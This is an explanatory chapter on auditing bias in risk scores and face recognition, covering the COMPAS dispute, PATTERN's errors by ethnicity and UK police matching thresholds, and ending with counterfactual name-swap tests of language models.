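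The auditor can then count false positives and false negatives in each group. To test calibration, the auditor sorts people by score and checks whether those with the same score reoffend equally often in every group. A simpler check is predictive parity, which holds if flagged people reoffend equally often in every group.

A score can be calibrated without having predictive parity. Suppose that in every group, 50% of people who score 6 and 80% of people who score 9 reoffend, and that people with either score are flagged. If one group's flagged members are split evenly between 6 and 9, 65% of them will reoffend. If four-fifths of another group's flagged members score 6 and the rest score 9, 56% of them will reoffend.

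### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the best-known group comparison. Through a public records request, reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

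The reporters used a follow-up period of two years, which Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, said the score was meant to cover. They counted new offences that led to a jail booking, but not traffic tickets or arrests for missing court. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters treated medium and high scores as flags because Northpointe's guide said supervision agencies took more interest in them.

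| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Angwin and colleagues based their May 2016 story on COMPAS's false positive and false negative rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated white defendants low-risk more often than Black defendants.

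The story also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score after adjustment for age, sex, previous offences and later reoffending. This figure comes from a statistical model and describes one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no previous offences who faces a felony charge and does not reoffend. The model's coefficients give such a man an 18% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 26% if he is Black. With five previous offences, the chances would be 45% and 57%, so the Black defendant would be about a quarter more likely to get such a score.

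The adjusted gap could appear even if COMPAS did not use race. The COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race, but it has many questions about things that the reporters' model left out. If the answers to those questions differ on average between Black and white defendants, the model's estimate for race will include their effect.

Northpointe replied in July 2016 that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A judge who sees a high score does not yet know whether the defendant will reoffend, so the company argued that the fair test is whether people flagged as high risk reoffend at the same rate in each group. COMPAS did fairly well on that test, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Any unfairness in these rates was against white defendants, because those who were flagged were slightly less likely to reoffend.

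Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positive rate. A higher cut-off reduces false positives, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between the groups' rates. When ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely to be flagged as their white counterparts.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* compares the groups using likelihood ratios, which divide the share of reoffenders whom the score flags by the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. The reporters concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but their own table shows the opposite. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of reoffending, and Black defendants started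 from higher odds. Multiplying their starting odds of 1.06 by 1.61 gives odds of 1.70 after a flag, or a 63% chance of reoffending. For white defendants, 0.65 times 2.23 gives 1.45, or 59%.

The dispute drew attention away from a difference between men and women. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk, 61.2% of the men and 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years. A judge who interpreted the rating the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

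ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing its data. It removed people with less than two years of records if they had not reoffended, but kept those who had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the overall base rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed, because the first is calculated only among non-reoffenders and the second only among reoffenders, and the mistake mainly changed the ratio between the two. The share of flagged people who reoffend does depend on that ratio. It drops from 61% to about 52% if the base rate is 36.2% and the error rates stay the same. The mistake therefore didn't undermine ProPublica's main finding, but it made a COMPAS flag look more reliable than it was.

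### Why both sides' figures were correct

ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's predictive values came from the same table. In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an equation that connects them. Let p be the base rate, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives:

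FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 50 people reoffend, and the score flags 30 of them. These 30 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 20 of the 50 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 30 people reoffend. The score flags 18 of them and 12 of the other 70, a false positive rate of about 17%.

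An agency could try to equalise the error rates instead. With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, the score would correctly flag 30 people in the first group and wrongly flag 10, so 75% of its flags would be right. In the second group it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 14, so only 56% would be right.

When base rates differ, then, no score that produces both false positives and false negatives can have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in every group. Better prediction narrows the gap in FPR. With a PPV of 0.9 and the same FNR of 0.4, the two groups' FPRs would be about 7% and 3%.

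The equation also helps show how much of a gap comes from base rates. If white defendants in Broward County had kept their own base rate but had the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27%. The rate for Black defendants was 45%, so most of the gap would have remained.

Choosing a measure is a moral question as well as a technical one. Supporters of equal predictive values, or of calibration, argue that officials have to act on a score without knowing the future, so a given score should correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. They add that false positive rates depend on each group's makeup. If more of a group's members have long records, more of them will score just above the cut-off, including many who never reoffend, even when identical records get identical scores.

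People who favour equal error rates focus on defendants who do not reoffend. In Broward County, 45% of Black defendants in this group received a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The base rates that explain this gap are calculated from arrests. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the explanation relies partly on a practice that critics consider unfair.

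An agency could equalize the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for one group, but the system would then fail a label-swapping test, as the amended score in Daniel's town did. In the United States, the agency would also face strict scrutiny.

### Searching for subgroups in the COMPAS data

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) presents a method of searching for subgroups with larger gaps than those between whole groups. The method starts with one group, such as Black defendants, and uses similar people outside it to estimate each member's chance of being flagged if membership made no difference. It then tries combinations of other characteristics, including sex, age, type of charge and number of previous offences, to find the subgroup whose flags depart furthest from these estimates.

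A search through so many combinations will always find some departure, so the researchers repeated the search on versions of the data with no real group difference. They counted a departure as significant only if these repeated searches rarely found one as large.

The search found the largest false positive gap for Black defendants among men. COMPAS flagged 44% of Black men who did not reoffend, compared with 19% of other men who did not. For both sexes together the rates were 42% and 20%, so the gap was already visible and was only somewhat wider among men. Searches based on calibration found no significant bias against Black defendants, which matches the pattern in the original dispute.

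COMPAS appeared well calibrated by age when Boxer and colleagues compared everyone under 25 with everyone older. But men aged 25 or over with five or fewer previous offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar records and scores. A judge relying on the score would have overestimated the older men's risk relative to the younger men's, and an audit that divided people only by age would have missed this error.

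The researchers also tested their method on artificial data where they knew the right answer. In one test, they raised a subgroup's real risk and its predicted risk together, so that the predictions stayed accurate. The searches based on error rates still reported a bias, while those that looked for different outcomes at the same predicted risk did not. A subgroup with a high false positive rate may therefore just have a high base rate. An auditor should check the subgroup's calibration before concluding that the score is biased.

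### PATTERN's errors by ethnicity

PATTERN's reviews cover a whole national prison system and five ethnic groups, while the COMPAS figures cover one county. The Justice Department began using PATTERN in January 2020, so the reviewers used older prison records to calculate the score each person would have received. PATTERN therefore had no influence on when these people got out or how officials treated them afterwards.

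The calculated scores may differ slightly from the scores that prisoners now receive. The tool's developers gave credit to people enrolled in a course for a high school equivalency certificate, but the prison bureau also gives it to people on the waiting list. On the general scales, the credit is worth one point for men and three for women, which is enough to move some people into a lower band.

The reviewers measured overall accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. PATTERN's AUCs, which the reviewers call strong, ranged from 0.745 to 0.776 across its four scales and follow-up periods of one, two and three years, based on the last assessment before release.

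AUCs also varied between groups. On the men's general scale, over three years, the AUC was .860 for Asian men, .799 for white men, .768 for Hispanic men, .753 for Black men and .734 for Native American men. But an AUC within a group depends only on the order of that group's scores. If PATTERN added ten points to every Black man's score, the AUC for Black men would stay the same, although many more of them would fall into the medium and high bands.

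The next table covers the men's general scale over three years. The reoffending rates for each band come from the counts at the end of the report.

| Men, general scale | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% | 28% |
| Reoffended, minimum band | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| Reoffended, low band | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% | 20% |
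| Reoffended, medium band | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% | 53% |
| Reoffended, high band | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% | 37% |

Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN rated Black men too high-risk for extra credit more than twice as often as white men. The gap resembles the one ProPublica found, but differences in base rates explain less of it. A group with the white men's positive predictive value and false negative rate but the Black men's base rate would have a false positive rate of 25%, well below the Black men's 41%. PATTERN also fails Northpointe's test, because 66% of flagged Black men reoffended, compared with 72% of flagged white men.

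The same risk band corresponds to different reoffending rates in different groups. Black men in the medium band reoffended about as often as Native American men in the low band (55% and 56%), but only the Native American men could qualify for the extra credit.

The false positive rate was 13% for Black women and 11% for white women, and base rates cannot explain any of that gap. Black women reoffended less often than white women (26.6% compared with 34.2%), so if the general scale had worked equally well for both groups, Black women would have had the lower false positive rate, at about 8%. The scale also put 64% of the women who did reoffend in the minimum or low band, so for women of every group the most common error was a missed reoffender.

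### Testing for differential prediction

Risk bands are wide, so one group's members may cluster near the top of a band and another's near the bottom. The reviewers therefore also compared people with the same number of points. A score shows differential prediction, a failure of calibration, when people with the same score reoffend at different rates depending on their group.

They fitted four regression models for each scale. The first predicted reoffending from ethnicity alone and the second from the score alone. The third, which provides the main test, used both:

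log(odds of reoffending) = a + b × score + c

The term c is zero for white people and has a separate value for each other group. If a given score indicates the same risk in every group, every c should be close to zero. A negative c means members of the group reoffend less often than white people with the same score, so the score overpredicts their risk relative to white people's. The fourth model allowed this gap to vary with the score, but in most cases the gap did not vary significantly.

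For Black men on the general scale, the third model gives an odds ratio of 0.71. At a score where half of white men reoffend, about 42% of Black men would. The gap is smaller at very high and very low scores and averages 6.6 percentage points over the whole cohort. The table gives these averages for every group, and an asterisk marks those that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Difference from white people with the same score, in percentage points | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
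|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | −7.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 | +0.9* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +2.2* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −2.1* | −9.9* | −3.3* |

The general scales overpredicted risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. The evidence is weakest for Asian women, because the cohort included only 96 of them, of whom 16 reoffended. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The general scales underpredicted risk for Native Americans by more than 11 points.

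The overprediction matters most near a cut-off between risk bands. Elsewhere in the report, each extra point on the men's general scale is associated with a 5% or 6% rise in the odds of reoffending, so an odds ratio of 0.71 corresponds to a difference of roughly six or seven points. A Black man who scored 45, in the medium band, was about as likely to reoffend as a white man who scored 39, in the low band.

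The difference for Black people is reversed on the violence scales, where Black men were more likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest for violence. Because the extra credit depends on both scales, a correction that lowered Black men's general scores and raised their violence scores would help some and harm others.

PATTERN's general scales have overpredicted Black people's risk since the first version, and rebuilding the tool in 2021 did not fix the problem or make it worse. The gap has since grown, rising for Black women from 6.9 points among people released in fiscal 2018 to 7.9 a year later. The National Institute of Justice calls the disparity its leading concern about PATTERN. By law, the institute must reduce such disparities as far as possible, but with five groups, a change that helps one may hurt another. PATTERN already has separate scales for men and women,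 but separate scales for each ethnic group would be an explicit racial classification.

### Moving the cut-offs

In April 2022 the attorney general changed the boundaries between bands on the two general scales. The reviewers say this reduced the tool's racial impact, meaning the difference between groups in how often people were placed in the higher bands. Under the new boundaries, 59% of Black men and 38% of white men were still in the medium or high band.

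Moving the boundary between risk bands cannot correct differential prediction, because the regression is based on points rather than bands. It can still narrow the gap in false positive rates by flagging fewer people. Suppose the cutoff for extra credit on the men's general scale moved from 40 points to 55, so that only men in the high band were flagged. Based on the report's counts, the false positive rate would drop from 41% to 15% for Black men and from 19% to 6% for white men. The gap would narrow from 22 percentage points to 8, but Black men's rate would still be more than double white men's. The scale would also fail to flag 55% of the Black men who reoffended and 65% of the white men who did.

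The latest review listed on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page in January 2026 covers people released in fiscal 2019. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) also tested the tool's accuracy and its neutrality between ethnic groups, but it is not an independent check because Labrecque and Hester were the government's consultants. The version with the 2022 boundaries was still the newest when GAO, Congress's audit office, published *Federal Prisons* in January 2026. A separate duty to report to Congress each year on the First Step Act expired in 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by March 2026.

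The reviewers had next planned to study people released in the year ending September 2020. Some of them received real PATTERN scores and may have been released earlier because of them. The group's first months after release also coincided with the pandemic and the protests of summer 2020, and both may have changed whom the police arrested.

### Rearrest and reconviction

Differences in policing can distort rearrest figures. Suppose two groups of 100 people leave prison, and 40 in each commit a new offence. Police patrol the second group's neighbourhoods more heavily, so they catch 30 of its offenders but only 20 of the first group's. They also arrest innocent people, 2 in the first group and 6 in the second. The recorded base rates are therefore 22% and 36%, even though 40% of each group reoffended.

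A score that predicted these arrests perfectly would pass a calibration test and still greatly exaggerate the difference in conduct between the groups. The same arrests may also raise people's scores the next time they enter the system.

Minor offences leave the most room for police discretion. Angwin and colleagues' measure of general reoffending included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence. PATTERN's general measure also counts returns to federal custody. People can be returned for breaking supervision rules as well as for a new crime, and supervision officers differ in how strictly they enforce those rules.

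On PATTERN's general scales, Black people had fewer new arrests than white people with the same score, by 6.6 and 7.9 points in the regression. Correcting for policing would probably widen this disparity. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the difference in actual offending is larger than the difference in arrests.

The violence scales are harder to interpret because Black men's higher rate of violent rearrest at a given score could reflect more violence, more police attention or both. Violent crimes usually have a victim who can report them, so arrests for violence may reflect actual offending more closely than drug arrests do. But PATTERN's definition of violence includes weapons offences, which police often discover by stopping and searching people. ProPublica used a narrower FBI definition that covers only murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated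 assault. Repeating the PATTERN regression without weapons offences would show how much of the difference depends on them.

The reviewers think the prison bureau's planned measure of reconviction might reduce some of the differential prediction, but they could not say when the data would be ready. In the imaginary example, if the courts convicted every guilty person the police arrested and acquitted everyone else, the recorded rates would become 20% and 30%. The gap would shrink from 14 points to 10 because innocent people who were arrested would no longer count as reoffenders. Those 10 points would remain because the courts cannot convict guilty people the police never arrested.

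Real courts would add other differences. Prosecutors decide which charges to drop, and a defendant who cannot afford bail may plead guilty to get out of jail sooner. If prosecutors drop fewer charges against one group, or more of its members plead guilty because they cannot afford bail, its reconviction rate will rise for reasons unrelated to conduct.

Reconviction is also slower and rarer than rearrest. A person arrested near the end of the third year may not have a verdict until the fourth, so the auditor must wait longer or undercount reconvictions. Only 285 of the 5,157 women in the PATTERN cohort had a new arrest for violence, and fewer would have a conviction, so estimates for the smaller ethnic groups would be even less certain. If reconviction rates differed between groups, as rearrest rates do, the equation would still apply, and no imperfect score could equalise all its error rates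 and predictive values.

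## Testing face recognition on different groups

Face recognition is easier to test than a risk score in one way, because the tester knows who is in every photograph. Nobody has to wait three years or rely on arrest records to learn whether the software was wrong. But the error rates depend on a threshold, which police can change.

### How a search works

In a test, the image of the unknown person is called the probe and the database of photographs is called the gallery. The software scores each gallery image for similarity to the probe, then lists the highest-scoring images as candidates, leaving out any below the threshold.

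If the gallery contains another photograph of the person in the probe, the search should return it. The true positive identification rate is the share of these searches that do. If the gallery contains no photograph of that person, any candidate would be someone else, so the search should return nothing. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one candidate.

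Suppose a tester searches for ten women who are not in the gallery, and the highest scores in the ten searches are 0.62, 0.66, 0.68, 0.71, 0.72, 0.74, 0.77, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.83. The same test on ten men gives scores that are each 0.05 lower. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate is 20% for women and zero for men. At 0.7 it is 70% and 40%, and at 0.85 it is zero for both. Only the threshold changes between these results, so a reported gap between groups is hard to interpret without it.

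### The test of the national police algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of version 5.5 of the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, taken in 2022 for an earlier test. The volunteers, aged 12 to 76, were actors and extras from agencies, and police cadets under 18. They stated their own ethnicity and gender. The report gives separate rates for Asian, Black and white people, but not for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity.

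The gallery held about 180,000 Metropolitan Police custody photographs, roughly 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men), so volunteers in every group could be matched against about the same number of strangers from their own group. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with a custody-style photograph of the volunteer in the gallery and 3,914 without one. With no threshold on the match score, the right photograph came first in all but three of the searches where it was in the gallery.

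The table shows how the rates changed as the laboratory lowered the threshold.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True positive rate** | | | | | |
| Everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| **False positive rate** | | | | | |
| Everyone | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
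| Black | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so the combined rate of 5.5% for Black people is misleading for both groups. An audit by sex alone would be just as misleading, because it would find rates of 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men even though the rate was only 0.1% for white women and was lower for Asian women than for Asian men. The overall gap between women and men at this threshold comes from Black women, and only a test that combines ethnicity with sex can show this.

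The rate at 0.8 also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. The laboratory did not combine age with ethnicity or sex, so its figures cannot show whether the rate was higher for young Black women than for older ones. Only 60 volunteers were Black women, so splitting them into four age bands would leave about 15 in each.

Some of the comparisons are also unstable because the numbers are small. The 0.04% rate for white people amounts to roughly one false positive in about 1,600 searches, so one more or one fewer would greatly change any ratio that uses it. The rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, which gives a 95% range of about 5% to 15%. Even 5% is far above the rates for white women and Black men, and the laboratory found the difference between Black women and Black men statistically significant.

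Ratios and gaps can also move in opposite directions. At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman was about 99 times as likely to return a stranger as a search for a white woman, and the gap was about 10 percentage points. At 0.7, it was five times as likely, but the gap was 57 points. Someone who looked only at the ratio might conclude that lowering the threshold had made the software fairer.

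Raising the threshold makes the software miss more correct matches, at rates that differ between groups. At 0.9 it returned no false matches, but it found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. For Black men the figure was 83%. A threshold that removes the disparity in false matches can therefore create one in missed matches, which can leave crimes unsolved or missing people unidentified.

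### The setting police used

The laboratory looked for thresholds within the operational range at which differences between groups were large enough to test. It chose 0.8 for this reason, not because police were known to use it. At 0.85, the differences in false positives were too small to reach statistical significance.

Wilding and Boffey found from internal documents that police have used at least two thresholds. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the system was more likely to return wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. In December 2025 the council and the Home Office refused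 to tell the reporters which threshold was in use.

The Home Office said that, at the setting police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the true positive rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8, higher at lower thresholds, and 97.4% at 0.85. The police setting was therefore probably 0.8 or lower. If it was 0.75, the corresponding false positive rate for Black women in the test was 38.5%, almost four times the figure in the headlines.

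The Home Office also said that the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". This seems inconsistent with the table, where the gaps appear at 0.8 and widen at every lower setting.

More recent figures suggest that police did not return to the higher threshold. They ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspection figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). That share is much closer to the 56% under the old threshold than to the 14% under the higher one, although a change in the kind of images police submit could also have raised it.

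The forces' complaint deserves consideration because a fall from 56% to 14% is large. But the figures count possible matches, some of which may be strangers. The higher threshold saved investigators' time if most of the lost candidates were strangers, but deprived them of real leads if most were the right people. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 lost fewer than 2% of true matches on the laboratory's photographs, but those were clear and mostly well posed, and the loss might be much greater with blurred security footage. Police could measure it by rerunning solved cases at both thresholds and counting how many correct identifications disappear.

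### From the test to real searches

A false positive does more harm to the stranger whose database photo is wrongly matched, and who may become a suspect, than to the unknown person in the image police are searching with. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also examined who appeared on the lists of possible matches. Most wrong candidates came from the same demographic group as the person in the search image, so which groups are wrongly listed depends partly on whom police search for.

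The laboratory recalculated its results as if the probes had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested between 2020 and 2022. The table shows which groups the top-ranked strangers came from after this adjustment.

| | Share of probes | Share of top-ranked strangers, no threshold | Share of top-ranked strangers, threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
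| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

With the threshold at 0.7, Black women made up 1% of the probes (the people searched for) and 9% of the strangers at the top of the list. With equal numbers of probes from each group, they would have made up 37% of those strangers. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probes can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

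An auditor should therefore record who appears in the probe images as well as how the software performs on them. In a different use of the technology, officers photograph someone on the spot and search for a match. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those South Wales Police selected for this in 2025, compared with about 7% of the local population. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) takes these figures from the Guardian. With this imbalance, false matches could affect minorities disproportionately even if the software's error rate were the same for every group. The figures do not show that officers chose people unfairly.

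The real gallery also holds 19 million photographs, roughly a hundred times as many as the one in the test, and each extra photograph is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. It is unbalanced too. If its photographs followed the arrest figures, it would hold about 190,000 images of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and about 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. False positives for white men could then rise much more than those for Black women, and the gap might be narrower in real searches than in the test. Only a test on the real database, or on a gallery with the same makeup, could measure that gap.

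### A different algorithm, and live cameras

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the NEC software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In retrospective searches, the software ranked the right person first every time, so Mansfield judged it equitable for that use. But these searches used no threshold, so a search for anyone missing from the gallery would return only strangers. The finding therefore covers how well the software finds people who are in the gallery, but not the people it lists by mistake.

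To test live cameras, Mansfield had volunteers walk through crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff, then replayed the video against a large watchlist. At the default threshold of 0.6, seven volunteers triggered false matches, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. At 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black volunteers triggered false matches than Asian or white volunteers. Mansfield recommended using 0.6 or higher where possible. But with only seven people affected at 0.6, the test could have detected only a very large difference, so the result is weak evidence that the software treats groups equally. The threshold also doesn't apply to other products, because each algorithm has its own scale, and a score of 0.6 on NEC's software can't be compared with 0.8 on Cognitec's.

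The false alert rate also depended on the watchlist's size. At a threshold of 0.6, Mansfield estimated one false alert for every 6,000 people passing a camera with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, and one in 60,000 with 1,000 faces. A force that keeps the tested threshold but expands its watchlist will produce more false alerts. Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying potential problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

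### Human review and the replacement algorithm

The Home Office responded to the December 2025 findings partly by arguing that people check every possible match before anyone acts on it. The police also reissued their training and guidance on these checks.

Human review can prevent many wrongful investigations, but it does not by itself make error rates equal across groups. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for white women, none of whom is in the gallery. At the test's rates for a threshold of 0.8, 99 of the searches for Black women and one of the searches for white women would return a stranger. If reviewers rejected nine in ten of these wrong candidates in both groups, about ten errors would remain for Black women and an average of 0.1 for white women. Total errors would fall by 90%, but the ratio between the groups would not change. Review is also difficult because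 the software returns the strangers who most resemble the probe. The laboratory did not test how well reviewers perform.

The Home Office also argued that it had bought a new algorithm, which it planned to test in operation in early 2026. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers software intended for a new national matching service. According to the Home Office, the replacement can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. This claim is modest by itself, because the old algorithm also showed no significant variation in false positives at 0.85, and police preferred a setting that returned more candidates. The new software's performance at the threshold police actually choose is more important.

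Even the old algorithm's results apply only to the version tested. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec says upgrades since version 5.5 have greatly reduced bias. The current version was 5.9, but police were still using 5.5, so the laboratory was right to test the older one.

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use retrospective searches, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. It found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some did too little checking before acting. In a few cases, officers relied on results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred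 images and images with several faces, both of which the laboratory's test had largely avoided.

These findings weaken the argument from human review, although they do not show how often human review fails. By November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match. The APCC (2025), which represents police and crime commissioners, attributed the lack of known harm more to luck than to design. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said that police were failing to log their searches, so people could become suspects without learning why. An auditor would need a record of each search, the reviewer's decision and the outcome to measure how many false matches get past human review and whom they affect.

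## Writing cases that differ only in a label

Label swaps come from correspondence studies, in which researchers send matched written applications under different names and compare the replies. In the best-known example, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names much more common among white babies, such as Emily and Greg, or among Black babies, such as Lakisha and Jamal, and assigned these names to the résumés at random. About one in ten applications with a white-sounding name led to a callback, against about one in fifteen with a Black-sounding name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traces the name tests now run on language models to this work in labour economics.

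Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés and compared averages over thousands of applications, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. Courts are harder to test because researchers can't bring invented defendants before a judge.

Language models remove both obstacles. A model that receives two versions of a file in separate requests cannot compare them, so the auditor can change one word and compare the answers. Testing is also cheap. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests hiring, lending and medical triage, and costs less than $10 to run on one model. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used 12 AgentFairBench profiles in each field and gave each profile 40 different names, making 480 files per field. However, models often recognise such tests, so some auditors disguise them.

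### Choosing the files

An auditor can use real case files or invented ones. Real files contain the detail and disorder of actual cases, which may affect how much weight a model gives to a label. For this reason, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, built the JudiFair test from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. But a model may have memorized the sentences imposed in published judgments during training, and other details in a file may still indicate the original defendant's group after the label is changed.

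Invented files are easier to control. Morla and colleagues produced 48 profiles of 40 to 75 words, with no name, pronoun, age or location, and no school or employer associated with a particular demographic group. They used software to check for gendered words and ages, then reviewed every warning by hand. One false alarm was the phrase "40-year-old", which described a parking structure.

They also made borderline cases the largest category. If a man with twenty convictions commits an armed robbery, a model will probably recommend prison whatever his ethnicity. A small bias is more likely to change the decision for a man with one earlier conviction who stole a laptop.

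An invented file can seem realistic but lack information needed for the decision. Morla and colleagues asked one practitioner in each field to rate the profiles, without telling them that the study was about fairness. The loan applications scored 4.33 out of 5 for realism but 2.92 for whether they contained enough information. A model might fill such gaps with assumptions about the applicant's group, so the missing information could produce a bias that would not appear with a complete file.

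In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) not only invented cases but also wrote 300 criminal justice cases around the actual charges, ages and prior records in ProPublica's COMPAS data. GPT-5.2 changed its decisions more often on the COMPAS-based cases than eleven models did on average on the invented ones. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that invented cases understate bias, but their comparison changes the model as well as the cases. Running GPT-5.2 on equal numbers of both kinds would be a fairer test.

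### Removing cases where the attribute matters in law

A label swap is a valid test only if the two versions deserve the same decision. Where the law allows the attribute to affect the outcome, the correct answers may differ, so the auditor should drop the case.

When Hu and colleagues swapped a defendant's occupation or education, they excluded crimes that officials commit in their duties, such as taking bribes. When they swapped age, they excluded defendants under 18 or over 75, for whom Chinese law has special rules. They list no exclusions for nationality, although China's criminal code allows courts to deport foreign offenders, either as the only punishment or alongside another. If a model gave a foreigner a shorter prison term, the difference might reflect the possibility of deportation.

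Whether a fact is relevant can also depend on the decision. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added single facts to descriptions of children arriving at a hospital, including their ethnicity, their insurance and whether they came by ambulance. They caution against interpreting every resulting change in urgency as the same kind of bias. The same caution applies to criminal cases. Homelessness is a poor reason to lengthen a burglary sentence, but a judge deciding on bail may need to know where the defendant will live.

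### Finding every passage that reveals the attribute

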